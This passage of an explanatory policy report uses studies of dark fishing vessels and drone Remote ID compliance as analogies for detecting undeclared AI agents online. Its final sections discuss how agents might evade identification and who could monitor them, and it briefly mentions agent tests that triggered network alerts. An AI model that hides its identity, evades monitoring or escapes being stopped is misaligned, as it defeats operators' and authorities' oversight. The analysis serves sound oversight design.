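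Gaps in the waters beside Argentina's fishing zone were more suspicious, and accounted for 16% of the hidden time. One vessel, the *Oyang 77*, switched off its transponder nine times near the boundary before Argentina's coast guard caught it and the authorities charged it with illegal fishing. Another, the *Lu Rong Yuan Yu 668*, switched its transponder off twice before the coast guard captured it for the same offence. The coast guard could use the gaps to decide where to look, but it still had to find the vessels.

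A suspicious meeting at sea can be lawful. One crew switched off their vessel's AIS but left a transmitter running on their fishing gear. The transmitter's signal showed the vessel meeting a refrigerated cargo ship to hand over its catch, a practice that can help crews sell illegally caught fish. Both vessels were authorised to make the transfer.

### Ships missing from public tracking

The method used by Welch and colleagues can't find a vessel that has never used AIS. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, searched for ships directly with satellite radar, which works at night and through clouds. They compared images from 2017 to 2021 with 53 billion AIS positions:

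1. Software searched the radar images for objects much brighter than the sea around them.
2. A neural network removed false detections and estimated the length of each vessel.
3. Other neural networks judged whether it was a fishing vessel, using its length and surroundings, such as the depth of the water and the distance to port.
4. The researchers used AIS positions from before and after each image to estimate where every broadcasting ship had been when the satellite passed. They then matched these ships to radar detections of a similar length.
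5. They counted any detection left without a match as "not publicly tracked".

On average, about 63,300 detectable vessels were in the study area at any moment, and roughly half were fishing. Between 72% and 76% of the industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21% to 30% of other vessels, such as cargo ships and tankers.

The radar found more than 95% of vessels over 50 metres long and about 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres, but a much smaller share of those under 25 metres. Paolo and colleagues estimate that at most about 2% of the detections were false. Identifying the type of vessel was harder, and the classifier was right 90.5% of the time in tests.

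These results are compatible with the much lower figure of 6% from Welch and colleagues, whose study covered vessels that used AIS and then went silent far from shore. Paolo and colleagues studied mainly coastal waters and included vessels that had never carried AIS. International rules let each country decide how far the AIS requirement applies to fishing vessels, as guidance from the UK government (2020) explains, so many of the untracked vessels were probably breaking no rule.

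Some vessels missing from AIS data may have been broadcasting. Satellites receive AIS poorly in parts of Asia, and some governments restrict the data that their shore stations collect. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes only 11% to 16% of unseen fishing activity to crews deliberately switching off AIS, and most of the rest to technical causes.

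In AIS data alone, Europe and Asia appear to have similar amounts of fishing, but 70% of the fishing vessels that Paolo and colleagues detected by radar were in Asia. Counts of AI agents that rely on declared names could be just as misleading.

Radar can also show where to investigate. The densest fishing in the world between 2017 and 2019 was west of the Korean Peninsula, with about 40 vessels per 1,000 square kilometres. Little of it had appeared on earlier maps. It peaked each May, when China restricts fishing in its own waters, and fell by 85% when North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic. This pattern is a reason to suspect illegal fishing, but a radar image can't show whether a vessel has permission to be there.

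In other places, an independent sensor can remove suspicion of hidden vessels, which a lack of AIS signals alone cannot do. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* combined radar with AIS and found almost no vessels in French Polynesian waters, which suggests that no large hidden fleet was operating there.

Both large studies relied on AIS data that companies collect and sell. In 2004, the IMO's safety committee condemned publishing such data online because doing so could endanger ships and ports. Public tracking has since helped researchers find possible illegal fishing, but the committee's concern still applies to crews sailing near pirates.

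### Drone signals that few police could use

Remote ID became compulsory in the United States on 16 September 2023. The FAA put off enforcement for six months because add-on transmitters were scarce and it had not finished processing applications for exempt flying sites.

More than a year after enforcement began, most drone registrations still did not list Remote ID equipment. ASSURE gives FAA figures for mid-April 2025:

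| Type of registration | Total | With Remote ID | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial and other non-recreational | 415,095 | 207,665 | 50.0% |
| Recreational | 456,169 | 139,166 | 30.5% |
| Both | 871,264 | 346,831 | 39.8% |

These figures don't show what share of flights broke the rule. A registered drone may be unused or flown only at an exempt site, and an equipped drone's transmitter may be broken. An owner can also move an add-on transmitter from one drone to another. Its signal still identifies the owner but not the particular drone, much as a travel company's signature identifies the company but not the particular AI agent.

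ASSURE measured actual flights with Remote ID receivers, which can't detect a drone that isn't broadcasting. A follow-up study with data to November 2025 used 166 sensors at 64 sites but had the same limitation. DroneXL (2026) reports that 58% of the flights it recorded in mapped areas near airports exceeded the height limits on the FAA's maps. Some pilots may have had special permission, but many were probably breaking the rules while broadcasting their identities.

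Finding drones that don't broadcast Remote ID requires a different kind of sensor. General Aviation News (2020) reports that before Remote ID was compulsory, researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University used a separate radio sensor to record 32 drones flying above 500 feet, including three above 1,500 feet. Comparing such detections with Remote ID signals could show how many drones aren't broadcasting. Paolo and colleagues made a similar comparison for ships.

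Even a correct Remote ID broadcast is of little use if nobody receives it. Drones send it over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and the company that supplied ASSURE's receivers estimates a range of about three nautical miles in cities and seven in the countryside. The FAA considered requiring drones to send the same information over the internet, which would have made it easier to collect, but dropped that requirement after public opposition and technical objections.

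Anyone within range can see where a drone's pilot is standing, or where the drone took off if it uses an add-on transmitter. Only the FAA can connect a drone's serial number to its owner's name, which it can share with authorised police and security staff. This hides the name from strangers, but it made identification slow for police. DRONELIFE reports that in January 2024 the FAA had 25 agents nationwide to help police and typically took 48 hours to answer a request for registration data. By comparison, most drone flights in ASSURE's study lasted less than 35 minutes.

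In *Drones* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the local, state and tribal police agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. GAO also warned that local police might not have the equipment to read the signal.

Access has since improved. By January 2026 the FAA had built a system that lets authorised users look up a drone's registration, and in March it showed police an app for viewing registration data on drones flying nearby. GAO had also recommended that the Department of Homeland Security set a plan and timeline for its own Remote ID app. The department had expected to finish that work by August 2025, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

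### Looking for silent agents

An equivalent of radar for AI agents would have to detect them without relying on what they declare. Several organisations already have part of the necessary information:

| Possible observer | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A website with a behavioural detector | Visitors that type, click or scroll like software | Who runs them, and agents that imitate people well |
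| A company that handles traffic for many websites | Similar visits across those sites | Activity on other sites |
| A cloud company | Connections from the servers it rents out, and which customer rents them | The contents of encrypted requests, and agents on home computers |
| A model provider | Calls to its models, and the accounts that make them | Agents that use other providers or privately run models |
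| A bank | Payments from its customers' accounts | Agents that don't spend money |

An operator can also monitor its own network, but the alerts, like Remote ID signals, are useful only if someone acts on them. After such alerts, the UK AI Security Institute stopped its agents, while OpenAI at first let its test continue.

Websites could adapt the method Paolo and colleagues used to estimate how many agents are undeclared, by counting the visitors that behave like agents and subtracting those with valid signatures. This is difficult because most visitors who don't identify themselves as agents are people, who have no duty to do so.

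Suppose a site gets 990,000 visits from people and 10,000 from agents, of which 2,000 are signed. Its detector flags 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. Among the unsigned visits, it would flag 7,200 by agents and 9,900 by people. An operator who knew these error rates could correct the estimate of the number of undeclared agents, but would still not know which of the 17,100 flagged visits were by agents, or how many of the undeclared agents were rogue.

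Some agents, like some ships, would have good reasons not to identify themselves. The price-checking bot that Gillmor imagined for a consumer group is a bit like a fishing vessel hiding from competitors. The private monitoring system for fishing vessels suggests a compromise in which the group would report the bot's activity to an independent body without identifying the bot to the shops. If a shop complained, that body could check whether the bot was responsible. The body would need strict limits on what data it stored and who could see it.

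Agents are also harder to track than ships. A ship can be in only one place, so if the same identity appears near Lisbon and Singapore at once, at least one signal is false. An agent can visit many websites at the same time, and its network address may belong to a server far from its operator. Seeing one identifier in several places therefore doesn't prove that someone has copied it.

Stopping an AI agent may achieve much less than detaining a ship, because the agent's operator can quickly start another copy with no visible connection to the old one.

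Ships eventually need fuel, repairs and somewhere to unload, which gives port inspectors a chance to examine them, though crews can delay this by transferring their catch at sea. AI agents need computing power, and many also need a hosted model, online accounts or a way to pay. The companies that supply these things could inspect agents, but a criminal who runs an open-weight model on a laptop could avoid most of those companies. The websites that agent visits would then have to stop it largely on their own.
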